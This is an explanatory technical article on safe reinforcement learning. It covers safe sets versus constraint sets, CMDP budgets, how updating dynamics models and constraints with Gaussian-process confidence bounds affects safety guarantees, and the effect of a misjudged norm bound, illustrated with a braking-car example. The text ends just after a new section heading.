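# Safely updating approximate models and constraint sets during reinforcement learning

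## Models, constraints and safe sets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot controlled by one) learns how to act by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect while pursuing the reward, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles or a maximum torque on a joint. If the agent knew exactly what its actions do and what it must avoid, it would mainly need computation to respect these limits. Real agents start with an approximate model of the world and a description of forbidden situations that may be wrong or overly cautious. Data from operation can improve both, and the problem is how to make these improvements without breaking the limits in the meantime.

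Reinforcement learning is usually formalized as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines in the standard way. At each step the agent is in a state s, a list of the quantities that matter, such as position and speed. It picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π assigns to every state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know P, which describes the real environment. The agent's dynamics model is the function or distribution it uses to predict the next state from the current state and action.

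### States that are allowed but doomed

A constraint function h expresses a safety requirement as an inequality. A state s is allowed when h(s) ≤ 0, though many papers on control use the opposite sign. The allowed states form the constraint set, and the rest form the failure set.

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and the constraint function is h = −d, so every state with d ≥ 0 is allowed. The brakes produce a constant deceleration b of 6 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/(2b), or about 8.3 m from 10 m/s. If the car is 1 m from the wall at 10 m/s, it satisfies the constraint, but it will hit the wall at more than 9 m/s even under full braking.

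The constraint set is therefore a poor guide to where the agent may go. The agent needs the safe set, the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the safe set for this system. A robot moving toward a wall at distance d and speed v, with maximum braking deceleration b, is safe exactly when d ≥ v²/(2b). The boundary of this set is a parabola in the plane of distance and speed. The states between the parabola and the wall satisfy the constraint, but no policy can keep satisfying it from there. Together with the failure set, these states make up the backward reachable tube, which Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, define as the complement of the largest safe set.

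The distinction matters in aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds, until an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft was inside the constraint set throughout the dive because it had not hit anything. The system had to act while a pull-up could still succeed, since responding only to contact with the ground would have been too late.

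A controller that looks one step ahead and rejects any action leading straight into the failure set has the same problem. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that such a controller can reach a state where every available action fails the check. Staying inside the safe set prevents this, because every safe state has, by definition, at least one action that leads to another safe state. The full safe set is often hard to compute, but an agent can use a smaller region with some loss of performance and no loss of safety, provided it can stay inside that region indefinitely.

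### A budget for expected cost, or a limit at every step

Much of safe reinforcement learning works with a softer kind of limit. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds a cost C(s, a) alongside the reward and requires that

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ K,

where K is a budget and the expectation runs over everything random: the starting state, the environment and the policy's own choices. Part of the appeal is convenience. Total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so an algorithm can subtract the cost, times an adjustable weight, from the reward and then learn as usual, raising the weight whenever the cost exceeds the budget.

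The alternative is to require h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, ranging from the CMDP's limit on expected total cost to a limit that must hold at each step with probability 1. Collision avoidance belongs at the strict end. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, then without discounting the CMDP permits a crash in one run out of a hundred. Because the expectation averages over starting states, a policy can even crash every time from one rare starting state and stay within the budget.

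The two kinds of limit coincide when the budget is zero. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations, so an undiscounted budget of zero means that the probability of a violation is also zero. But reaching that budget is difficult for a learner. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, point out that expected cost measures safety only in aggregate. It does not directly indicate whether the present state leads to a violation later, and the learner has less to learn from as violations become rare.

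They tested this on a braking problem much like the car's, with distance and speed as the state, and evaluated each trained policy from the same 15 starting states. Three CMDP algorithms (PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP) produced policies that failed to stop in time from at least one of them. A fourth, CPO, always stopped, but its performance fell 39% short of the optimum on average. Hao and colleagues' own method, which learns a signal for future violations, always stopped and came within about 1%. Fifteen states make a small test, and the comparison comes from the inventors of the winning method. Still, a policy that is fine on average and fails from a particular state is just what one would expect from a limit on an average. (Hao and colleagues write "safe set" for the constraint set; definitions need checking when one moves between papers.)

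### Safety of the final policy and safety during learning

Methods also differ in when the limit applies. Learning produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish methods that make only the last policy safe from methods that keep every policy in the sequence safe. According to Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, CMDP approaches typically guarantee safety only for the final policy, not during learning.

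This hardly matters for an agent that trains in a good simulator, since crashes there do no harm, but it matters when no simulator is accurate enough and the agent must learn on the real system. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat this case and add a realistic condition that nobody can halt a run just before a violation, as with a car moving at speed. The agent must therefore stay in the safe set, where it can keep satisfying the constraints forever, and not just in the constraint set. Prajapat and colleagues go further and forbid resets between runs, so the agent learns from one unbroken trajectory.

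Zhao and colleagues describe two ways of staying safe throughout learning. The first is to fix a set of policies in advance that prior knowledge shows to be safe, and to return the learner to that set whenever it leaves. This requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The second is to start from a safe initial policy and admit new ones only after the data have confirmed that they are safe. This method needs less prior knowledge, but it explores more cautiously and depends entirely on a sound way of updating the agent's beliefs.

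### A brake of uncertain strength

For the car at 10 m/s, suppose b is known only to lie between 4 and 8 m/s². Each value in this interval gives a different dynamics model, and the model set consists of all the models still considered possible. Yang and colleagues generalize this to a function that maps each state and action to a set of possible next states. They call the function well-calibrated if that set always contains the true next state. With noisy data, the model set is usually required only to contain the true model with a stated probability.

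To guarantee that the car stops before the wall, its controller must be pessimistic and satisfy the constraint under every model in the set. It must therefore start braking at least 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m from the wall, which is the stopping distance with the weakest brake. An optimistic controller, which only has to satisfy the constraint under one favourable model, would wait until 6.25 m, and the car would hit the wall for any b below 8.

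Now the car performs some test stops, and the data narrow b to between 5 and 7 m/s². The required distance falls to 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. Although the brakes and the wall haven't changed, the car's permitted speed at 10 m from the wall rises from 8.9 to 10 m/s. If b is really 6 m/s², the required distance is still 1.7 m longer than necessary, and later data could reduce it.

The update can also go wrong. Suppose b is really 4.5, so narrowing the range to 5–7 was a mistake. The old rule would have kept the car safe, but the new one sends it into the wall at about 3 m/s. An update can safely discard only false models from the model set.

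The test stops must also obey the 12.5 m rule. The central difficulty of the subject is that the data needed to relax the limits must be collected under the current limits. This difficulty is mild for the car because b is the same everywhere, so a hard stop begun 30 m from the wall is as informative about b as one begun at 10 m. If the road near the wall might be slippery, however, stops made far away establish little about the last few metres, and the car may enter those metres only at a speed that would be safe on the worst surface not yet ruled out.

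Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The largest set of state–action pairs that is safe under every model in the current model set can grow only if an update rules out some predicted outcome for a pair outside it. Because all the data come from inside the safe set, this requires an assumption that relates unvisited situations to visited ones. Yang and colleagues assume a bound on how fast the dynamics can vary. With such an assumption, the agent can alternate between computing the largest safe set under the current model set and using data from that safe set to shrink the model set. They prove that the safe set never shrinks and the model set never grows. The process stops when neither step changes anything, and it can stop early.

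How early the procedure stops depends on where it starts. Yang and colleagues tested it on a grid version of the double integrator, an object whose acceleration the controller sets, which is essentially the car again. When the agent knew the dynamics exactly in a small neighbourhood of rest, it recovered 100% of the largest possible region in 8 rounds. It stopped after one round, with 0.04% of that region, when it knew the dynamics exactly only at the resting point itself. On a pendulum, with a larger starting region, it reached about half of the maximum. Approximations in the algorithm may explain some of the shortfall, but the theory does not guarantee reaching the maximum anyway.

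### Refining the model and refining the constraint

So far we have assumed that the wall's position is known exactly. If the car's estimate of that position could be off by up to 2 m, the constraint itself is uncertain, and the car must allow for the wall being 2 m closer than estimated. This adds 2 m to the margin, regardless of how well the car can brake.

| Distance from the wall's estimated position at which a car at 10 m/s must start braking | Wall position known | Wall position uncertain by 2 m |
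|---|---|---|
| b between 4 and 8 m/s² | 12.5 m | 14.5 m |
| b between 5 and 7 m/s² | 10 m | 12 m |

Moving down the table refines the dynamics model, and moving left refines the constraint. Either one enlarges the region that the car can certify as safe. Better knowledge of the wall moves the estimated failure set, and the backward reachable tube moves with it. Better knowledge of the brakes changes only the tube because, as Qadri and colleagues stress, the tube depends on the dynamics and the failure set does not. This is why a constraint inferred from a safe driver's behaviour tends to reflect that driver's dynamics.

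Refinement can also tighten the limits. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) simulated a vehicle evading a pursuer and halved the vehicle's maximum turning rate partway through to mimic an engine failure. The tube grew at once, and a state that had been safe was now inside it. No controller could now guarantee the vehicle's safety during the failure, but one with the updated tube began evading immediately and narrowly escaped by holding out until the fault cleared. A controller that kept the old tube continued toward its goal, reacted late and collided. Their framework treats a change in an obstacle's size or position in the same way, as a parameter on which the tube depends.

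Much of the literature refines either the model or the constraint set and takes the other as given. Yang and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues both assume a known constraint and learn the dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues also cite earlier work that learns an uncertain constraint but requires the dynamics to be known exactly. The two tasks give the agent different things to observe. Every stop the car makes yields data about b, but none about the wall unless the car has a sensor that can detect it or somebody supplies the information. Only a collision would show for certain where the wall is.

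## What must be known before learning starts

In the braking example, the car's deceleration b was known from the start to lie between 4 and 8 m/s², and every guarantee about the wall depended on that interval. Test stops alone could not have established it, because however many stops the car makes, some assumption has to connect past stops to future ones.

### Why data alone cannot certify a model

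For a state s and an action a, let S₊(s, a) be the set of all next states that can occur. A controller that must never fail needs an estimate Ŝ₊(s, a) that contains S₊(s, a) for every s and a. Let η be the probability, given the data, that the estimate meets this condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) states as a "Fundamental Limitation" that no finite data set can guarantee η = 1 without further assumptions about the system, unless the estimate is the entire state space. Such an estimate is useless, because it includes the failure set and so makes every action look unsafe.

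An outcome missing from a finite record may be impossible or merely rare. Suppose the car has made 100 test stops, all with decelerations between 5 and 7 m/s². This record fits a sound brake that always stays in that range, but it also fits a faulty brake that fails completely once in 10,000 stops and otherwise behaves identically. The faulty brake would produce the same record with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, so the record gives almost no reason to believe that the brake is sound. Only the faulty brake can send the car into the wall on the next stop. A million clean stops would rule out this fault for practical purposes, but not one that occurs once in a hundred million stops.

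Data can also fail to cover some places, such as the stretch of road near the wall that might be slippery. If every test stop ended more than 5 m from the wall, the data would be the same whether the last 5 m were dry or icy, and more stops of the same kind would never distinguish the two. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster", and the agent cannot predict which. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent without any model can discover unsafe transitions only by trial and error, which makes violations inevitable.

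The faulty brake calls for a known bound on the noise, which excludes rare extreme outcomes, and the icy road calls for a smoothness assumption, which lets data from visited states inform predictions about unvisited ones. Zanon and Gros suggest that restricting the class of functions that can describe the true system might overcome the limitation of their method, but they leave this to later work and accept an η below 1.

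### Assumptions about the dynamics

Most methods restrict the dynamics in this way. Prajapat and colleagues assume that the unknown part of the dynamics belongs to a particular family of smooth functions and that its norm, which grows with the function's size and roughness, is at most a known number B. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption, with the unknown part defined as the difference between the real system and a prior model, which might come from a simulator or from old data. B then limits how wrong the prior model can be.

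The assumption about noise determines what kind of safety is possible. Zanon and Gros point out that a constraint can hold at every step with probability 1 only if the possible outcomes are bounded. Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so no policy can keep the system inside a bounded region with certainty. They limit the expected cost instead. Prajapat and colleagues assume bounded noise, which lets them require the constraint to hold at every step.

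A finite list of possible systems is a much stronger assumption. If we assume the road is dry, wet or icy, a few stops may be enough to tell which it is, but the list leaves out other possibilities, such as an oily road. Plaut and colleagues note that a finite list makes it easy to compute how likely each system is given the data, but they consider it unrealistic in many settings.

Data can refute these assumptions, such as a noise bound or a value of B, but cannot confirm them, just as 100 successful stops cannot confirm that a brake is sound. They need justification from other sources, such as physics or the manufacturer's tests.

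### A safe place to start

Restricting the class of dynamics is of little use if no single policy is safe under all of them, so Vignola and colleagues also assume that at least one policy keeps its expected cost below the budget, by some fixed margin, under every dynamics model in the initial class. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) assumes a known cautious controller and a known region that the system never leaves under that controller. The agent can collect its first data inside this region even if its model is badly wrong. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, consider such knowledge common in practice, because many systems have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. For example, a car can stay parked, although an aircraft in flight has no equivalent policy.

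The agent needs a known starting policy, and it can explore more often if that policy's expected cost is well below the budget. At the start of each episode (one attempt, after which the agent returns to a starting state), Stradi and colleagues' algorithm chooses randomly between the known policy and a more promising one. Suppose the budget is 10, the known policy has an expected cost of 6, and the new policy's might be as high as 18. The algorithm can choose the new policy with probability 1/3, because ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 18 = 10. If the known policy's expected cost is 9, this probability falls to 1/9, and the agent learns about the new policy a third as often.

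*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows how a thin margin delays learning. Let d be the margin of the known policy and ρ the largest margin that any policy achieves. The paper's algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, which takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, and then uses it as the new starting policy. With high probability, the algorithm stays within the expected-cost budget throughout. Regret is the total loss in excess of what the best permitted policy would have incurred over the same T episodes. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can beat a regret of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), apart from logarithmic factors. Since d appears only in the term that does not grow with T, a poor starting policy causes a delay at the beginning, which doubles when d is halved, but it need not slow the agent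 down permanently.

### The ability to return

Standard exploration algorithms tend to assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which would mean that no mistake is permanent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much. It defines safety by whether the agent can return. Finding every policy that guarantees a return is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, so the proposed method searches a smaller set and may miss the best policy.

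This requirement excludes states that no ordinary constraint would forbid. For example, the floor of a crater may be flat and harmless, but a rover may be unable to climb out. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover avoids both directly unsafe steps and steps that would leave it stuck.

Episodic methods often assume that someone returns the agent to the start after each episode. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) instead proves that a reset succeeds with probability at least 1 − ξ. It separately proves that each trajectory its algorithm selects has a safety level of at least 1 − ε. Prajapat and colleagues allow no resets. They require every plan to end in a known safe set under all models in the model set, but the agent can replan before it gets there, so it rarely has to spend time going back.

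### Safe regions that exploration cannot reach

The starting point also limits where safe exploration can end. Suppose the car's braking controller has one adjustable setting. Settings from 0 to 3 and from 6 to 10 are safe, but anything in between makes the brakes pulse so badly that the car hits the wall. A learner that starts at 1 can move safely up to nearly 3, where the safety margin is almost zero. From there, an assumption about how fast the margin can change is not enough to show that a jump to 6 is safe. If the best setting is 8, the learner will not find it, no matter how much data it collects.

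Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The set of truly safe policies is in general disconnected, so they analyze only policies that can be reached from the already certified ones along an unbroken path of safe policies. "Close to optimal" in their theorems means close to the best policy in that connected part. In the example, this would be the best setting below 3.

The safe set can also be disconnected. Yang and colleagues' condition for enlarging it permits adding a separate region in principle, provided that every outcome the model set allows from that region stays within the enlarged set. But inferences based on smoothness weaken with distance, and exploration usually spreads across the boundary of the certified region, so they expect the agent to end up with the connected piece that contains its starting point. To explore another piece, someone has to start the agent there,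 which requires already knowing that the piece is safe.

*GoSafe* (2021) partly overcomes this limit. An earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, runs only policies that it can certify beforehand, so it stays in the part of the policy space where it began. GoSafe can also try uncertified policies, because a bad policy usually takes some time to cause a failure. It monitors the state and switches to a backup policy while the backup can still prevent a violation. For example, the car could try setting 8 and return to a safe setting if it came too close to the wall. Under assumptions about the dynamics, GoSafe finds the globally best policy and avoids failures with high probability. It still needs states in which the backup is known to work, so it can reach a separate region of safe policies more easily than a separate region of safe states.

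### Four meanings of a safety guarantee

Two methods can both be "provably safe" and permit very different numbers of crashes. Yang and colleagues offer the strictest kind of guarantee, under which the agent is certain never to violate the constraint. Their theorem applies only if the model set is well-calibrated and the other assumptions hold.

Prajapat and colleagues guarantee safety throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ does not grow with the length of the run. The guarantee holds because, with at least that probability, the true dynamics stay inside the model set through every update, and no violation occurs as long as they do. If the true dynamics fall outside the set, the agent is relying on a wrong model set, and nothing limits how often it fails.

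Vignola and colleagues, like Stradi and colleagues, limit the expected cost of each episode, and this limit holds with high probability. An individual episode can still go over budget. When the algorithm draws lots between two policies, an episode can cost 18 under a budget of 10, because the policy that costs 18 is acceptable as long as the algorithm was sufficiently more likely to pick the other one.

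The weakest of the four is a limit on the long-run average violation rate. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a method that switches from a task policy to a safer one when a learned safety score is likely to drop too low. The fraction of steps with too low a score is at most α plus a term that vanishes over time, but the score can still be too low at any given step. Because the score only approximates real safety, α does not bound the crash rate.

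The table compares the four over 1,000 episodes. It assumes that a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, that episodes are independent, that the agent uses its full allowance, and that the average rate counts crashes.

| Guarantee | What it permits over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Certain given the assumptions | No crash |
| Probability at least 99% over the whole run | No crash in 99 of 100 deployments, and any number in the remaining one |
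| Expected cost of at most 0.01 per episode | About 10 crashes, with a chance of about 1 in 23,000 of none |
| Long-run average violation rate of 1% | About 10 crashes, possibly all in a row, and more if the average has not settled |

If each episode carries a 1% risk of a crash, the chance of no crash in 1,000 episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To raise that chance to 99%, the agent would need a risk of about 0.001% per episode, a thousand times smaller. Small risks add up in the same way within a single long run. Plaut and colleagues therefore measure safety by the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and they want the total risk to approach zero. Much of learning theory requires only that the average error approach zero, which still allows many disasters.

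*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) acknowledges the same gap. It bounds the failure probability of each intermediate policy but notes that this does not determine the total number of failures. If the permitted probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the bound on the total grows with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times as much experience allows ten times as many failures.

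### Failures when no safe start is known

Without a known safe policy, an agent generally cannot learn without some failures. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and others that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can satisfy the constraints in every round with high probability and also bring its average performance up to that of the best permitted choice. The proof is for the simplest learning problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and there are no states.

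*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit in which each unsafe action a causes damage with probability μₐ. The agent discards an action the first time it does damage, so there are at most as many damaging events as unsafe actions. An unsafe action lasts 1/μₐ trials on average, so the expected number of unsafe trials is at most the sum of 1/μₐ over the unsafe actions, even if learning never stops. An action that does damage half the time adds 2 trials to this bound, and one that does damage 1% of the time adds 100.

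In a problem with states, damage may appear several steps after the action responsible for it. Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of unsafe trials by

(L + 1) · (|S||A|/ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, L is the longest delay before damage can show, and ρ here stands for the smallest nonzero transition probability. They tested the idea on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle, with 28,224 combinations of state and action. For a problem of this size the bound is at least 290,000, though they describe it as loose. The robot learned which actions to avoid over two million episodes. An agent with this knowledge then reached its goal in all 100 test trajectories, while an ordinary learner still failed about half the time after 50,000 episodes of its own. The comparison leaves out the collisions in the two million episodes,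 which were harmless only because the robot was simulated.

For CMDPs, Stradi and colleagues show how prior knowledge reduces constraint violation. They add up only the amounts by which episodes exceed the constraint limits, so a safe episode cannot offset an earlier violation. If the agent knows only that some policy satisfies the constraints, their algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If some policy satisfies them with a margin ρ but the agent does not know which one, the total stays below a constant. Zuo and Stradi give the order of this constant as 1/ρ⁴, so halving the best available margin raises the bound sixteenfold. If the agent knows a policy with a margin, the total is zero with high probability.

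Clearly unsafe states take fewer visits to identify than marginally unsafe ones. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), an unsafe state whose cost exceeds the limit by g can go undetected for a number of visits proportional to 1/g². A state over the limit by 0.1 may therefore take 25 times as many visits to identify as one over by 0.5. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) seeks a similar result for control, a finite bound on total mistakes whichever system in a known class is the real one. These upper bounds do not show that this many failures are necessary.

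They also require an agent that survives its failures. To handle irreparable failures, Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They assume that the mentor's advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, with an added risk of at most L times the distance between the situations, where L is now a smoothness constant. Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another.

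Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. A wrong guess causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 50,000, whereas the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

If the agent knows in advance a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's, it can act on its own in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps grows, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns this into a general method for converting any algorithm that performs well in the standard setting into one that avoids catastrophe.

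## Updating a dynamics model with statistical confidence bounds

So far the car's model set has been an interval for a single number, the deceleration b. Usually the unknown is a function. For example, brakes may work differently at different places and speeds, so the agent needs a range of possible outcomes for every state and action, including those it has never tried. Prajapat et al. and Vignola et al. both compute such ranges with Gaussian process regression, and their safety proofs depend on it.

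### Gaussian process regression

Suppose the deceleration depends on the position x along the road, with b(x) = 6 + f(x), where 6 m/s² is a prior guess and f is the unknown deviation from it. We model f as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The prior mean of f(x) is 0 everywhere. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′), so k(x, x) is the prior variance at x. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), which equals 1 when x = x′ and falls toward 0 as the points move apart. It falls more slowly when the length scale ℓ is larger, so a reading at one place helps predict values farther away.

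Suppose the agent takes readings y = (y₁, …, yₜ) of f at the points x₁, …, xₜ, with noise variance λ. Conditioning the prior on these readings gives a posterior distribution with mean and variance

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ y

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x),

where kₜ(x) lists the kernel values between x and each visited point, Kₜ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of visited points, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at its prior value, and readings can only lower it. It depends on where the agent took its readings but not on how they came out, so the agent can calculate in advance how much a planned test would narrow the range.

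Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the range extends two posterior standard deviations either side of the mean. Before any measurement, the half-width is 2 everywhere, so b lies between 4 and 8 m/s², as in the original example. The car then measures exactly 6 m/s² at one spot. The variance there falls to 1 − 1/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0099 and the standard deviation to about 0.1. The half-width drops to about 0.2, so b lies between 5.8 and 6.2 m/s² at that spot. If the length scale is 5 m, however, the half-width is still 1.6 at 5 m from the spot and almost 2 at 15 m.

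For a general system, the input x becomes a state–action pair, and each component of the next state gets its own Gaussian process.

### From ranges to a model set

The ranges define a model set, which consists of every function that stays inside them everywhere. Prajapat and colleagues also require a function to stay inside the ranges from all earlier updates:

Fₙ = { f : |fᵢ(s, a) − μₘ,ᵢ(s, a)| ≤ βₘ σₘ,ᵢ(s, a) for all s, a and i, and all m ≤ n }.

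The index i runs over the state components, and m runs over the updates so far. The multiplier β, fixed at 2 in the example, sets how many standard deviations the range extends.

Suppose the car takes a second reading at the same spot and gets 6.2. The new range is 5.96 to 6.24, which extends slightly beyond the old range of 5.80 to 6.20. The model set keeps only the overlap, 5.96 to 6.20. The set can therefore never grow, so a policy that is safe under every model in it remains so after every later update. But if the range at any update misses the true function, the rule permanently excludes that function from the set.

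A multiplier of 2 is too small to prevent this. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, but that figure applies to one point at one time, and the model set needs ranges that hold at every point and every update together. The 95% is also an average over functions drawn at random from the prior, whereas the car's brakes and the road determine one fixed function. A user wants the ranges to be reliable for that function, with only the noise in the readings treated as random.

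### How large the multiplier must be

Prajapat and colleagues take their multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013:

βₙ = B + √( ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(d/δ) ).

Here d is the number of state components, δ is the permitted probability of error, and B is a known bound on the norm of each component of the unknown function. (They write √β for the multiplier called β here.) The noise need not be normal, but large values must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance λ. The true dynamics then belong to Fₙ for all n at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

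For the car, with d = 1, δ = 0.01 and B = 2, the determinant after one reading is 101, and β is 2 + √(4.6 + 9.2), or about 5.7. The half-width at the measured spot is therefore 0.57, almost three times the 0.2 from the fixed multiplier. After 100 readings at that spot, β has risen only to 6.3, while the standard deviation has fallen to 0.01, so the half-width is about 0.06.

The logarithm in the formula is twice the information gain, ½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ), which measures how much the readings have reduced the uncertainty about f. Repetition adds little to it. In the example, the first reading contributes 2.3 and the next 99 together contribute another 2.3. Readings at new places add more. Vignola and colleagues replace the actual information gain with the largest value that any choice of the same number of points could produce, and use

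βₙ = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ)) ),

where γ is this maximum information gain. This version is more cautious, but one can evaluate it before any data exist, which allows them to bound in advance how many episodes the agent will need. Their bound requires γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of readings, a condition that common kernels such as the squared exponential satisfy.

Repeated updating is safe because the guarantee holds for all n at once. If it covered only one update at a time, the risk could build up over successive updates, as it does with a fixed risk per episode. The agent also looks for actions that give a high reward and appear safe, so it is likely to act on a range that wrongly makes an unsafe action look safe. Because δ covers the whole run, the agent may update at any time and use everything it has observed to choose its next test.

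### What the norm bound means

All of this depends on B, the bound on the size and roughness of the unknown function. The relevant norm belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains the functions one can build by adding scaled copies of the kernel, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), along with the limits of such sums. For a finite sum the norm is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

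*Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) interprets the norm as a measure of complexity, which rapid variation inflates.

If the prior variance is 1, a function's absolute value never exceeds its norm, so B = 2 implies that b stays between 4 and 8 m/s². But b can stay in that range even when the norm of f is much larger than 2. Suppose the road has ten well-separated patches, some with better grip and some with worse, and f is a bump of height 2 or −2 on each. The deceleration stays between 4 and 8, but the norm of f is √(10 × 2²), or about 6.3. With twenty patches, it is about 8.9. Knowing the range of the brakes is therefore not enough to determine B. The same is true if B is read as the gap between simulator and reality, as Vignola and colleagues do, because a limit on the size of the simulator's error doesn't determine how irregularly that error varies.

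### What happens when B is wrong

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024) tested how much the multiplier matters in practice. They studied SafeOpt-type algorithms, which tune a system's settings through a series of experiments and must avoid any setting whose performance falls below a threshold. The unknown function here maps settings to performance rather than states and actions to next states, but the ranges come from the same formulas. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had replaced the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb. GoSafe fixed it at 3 and the 2016 study with the simulated rover fixed it at 2, but the guarantee does not hold with such constants.

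A first test used 100 random functions with norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function, it used 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings, all taken between 0 and 1, and checked whether ranges with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. On average, the ranges missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. This number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

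A range that misses the true value does no harm if the algorithm never acts on it, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran the complete algorithm. They again used 100 functions with norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 experiments per run. The permitted error probability δ was 1%.

| Safety rule | Runs that could not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
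|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Formula with B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO (explained below) | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the algorithm exceeded its 1% limit thirteenfold on the worst function, although the average of 0.86% was below the limit. The limit is supposed to hold for each function separately, and someone tuning a real machine has only one function. The kernel also has to be right. In a further test, the algorithm had the correct norm but assumed a length scale four times too long, and violations occurred again.

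Overestimating B is safe, but a very large value may prevent the system from learning anything. The algorithm was unable to explore in 30% of runs with the correct B and in 68% with twice that value.

### Why engineers cannot simply work out B

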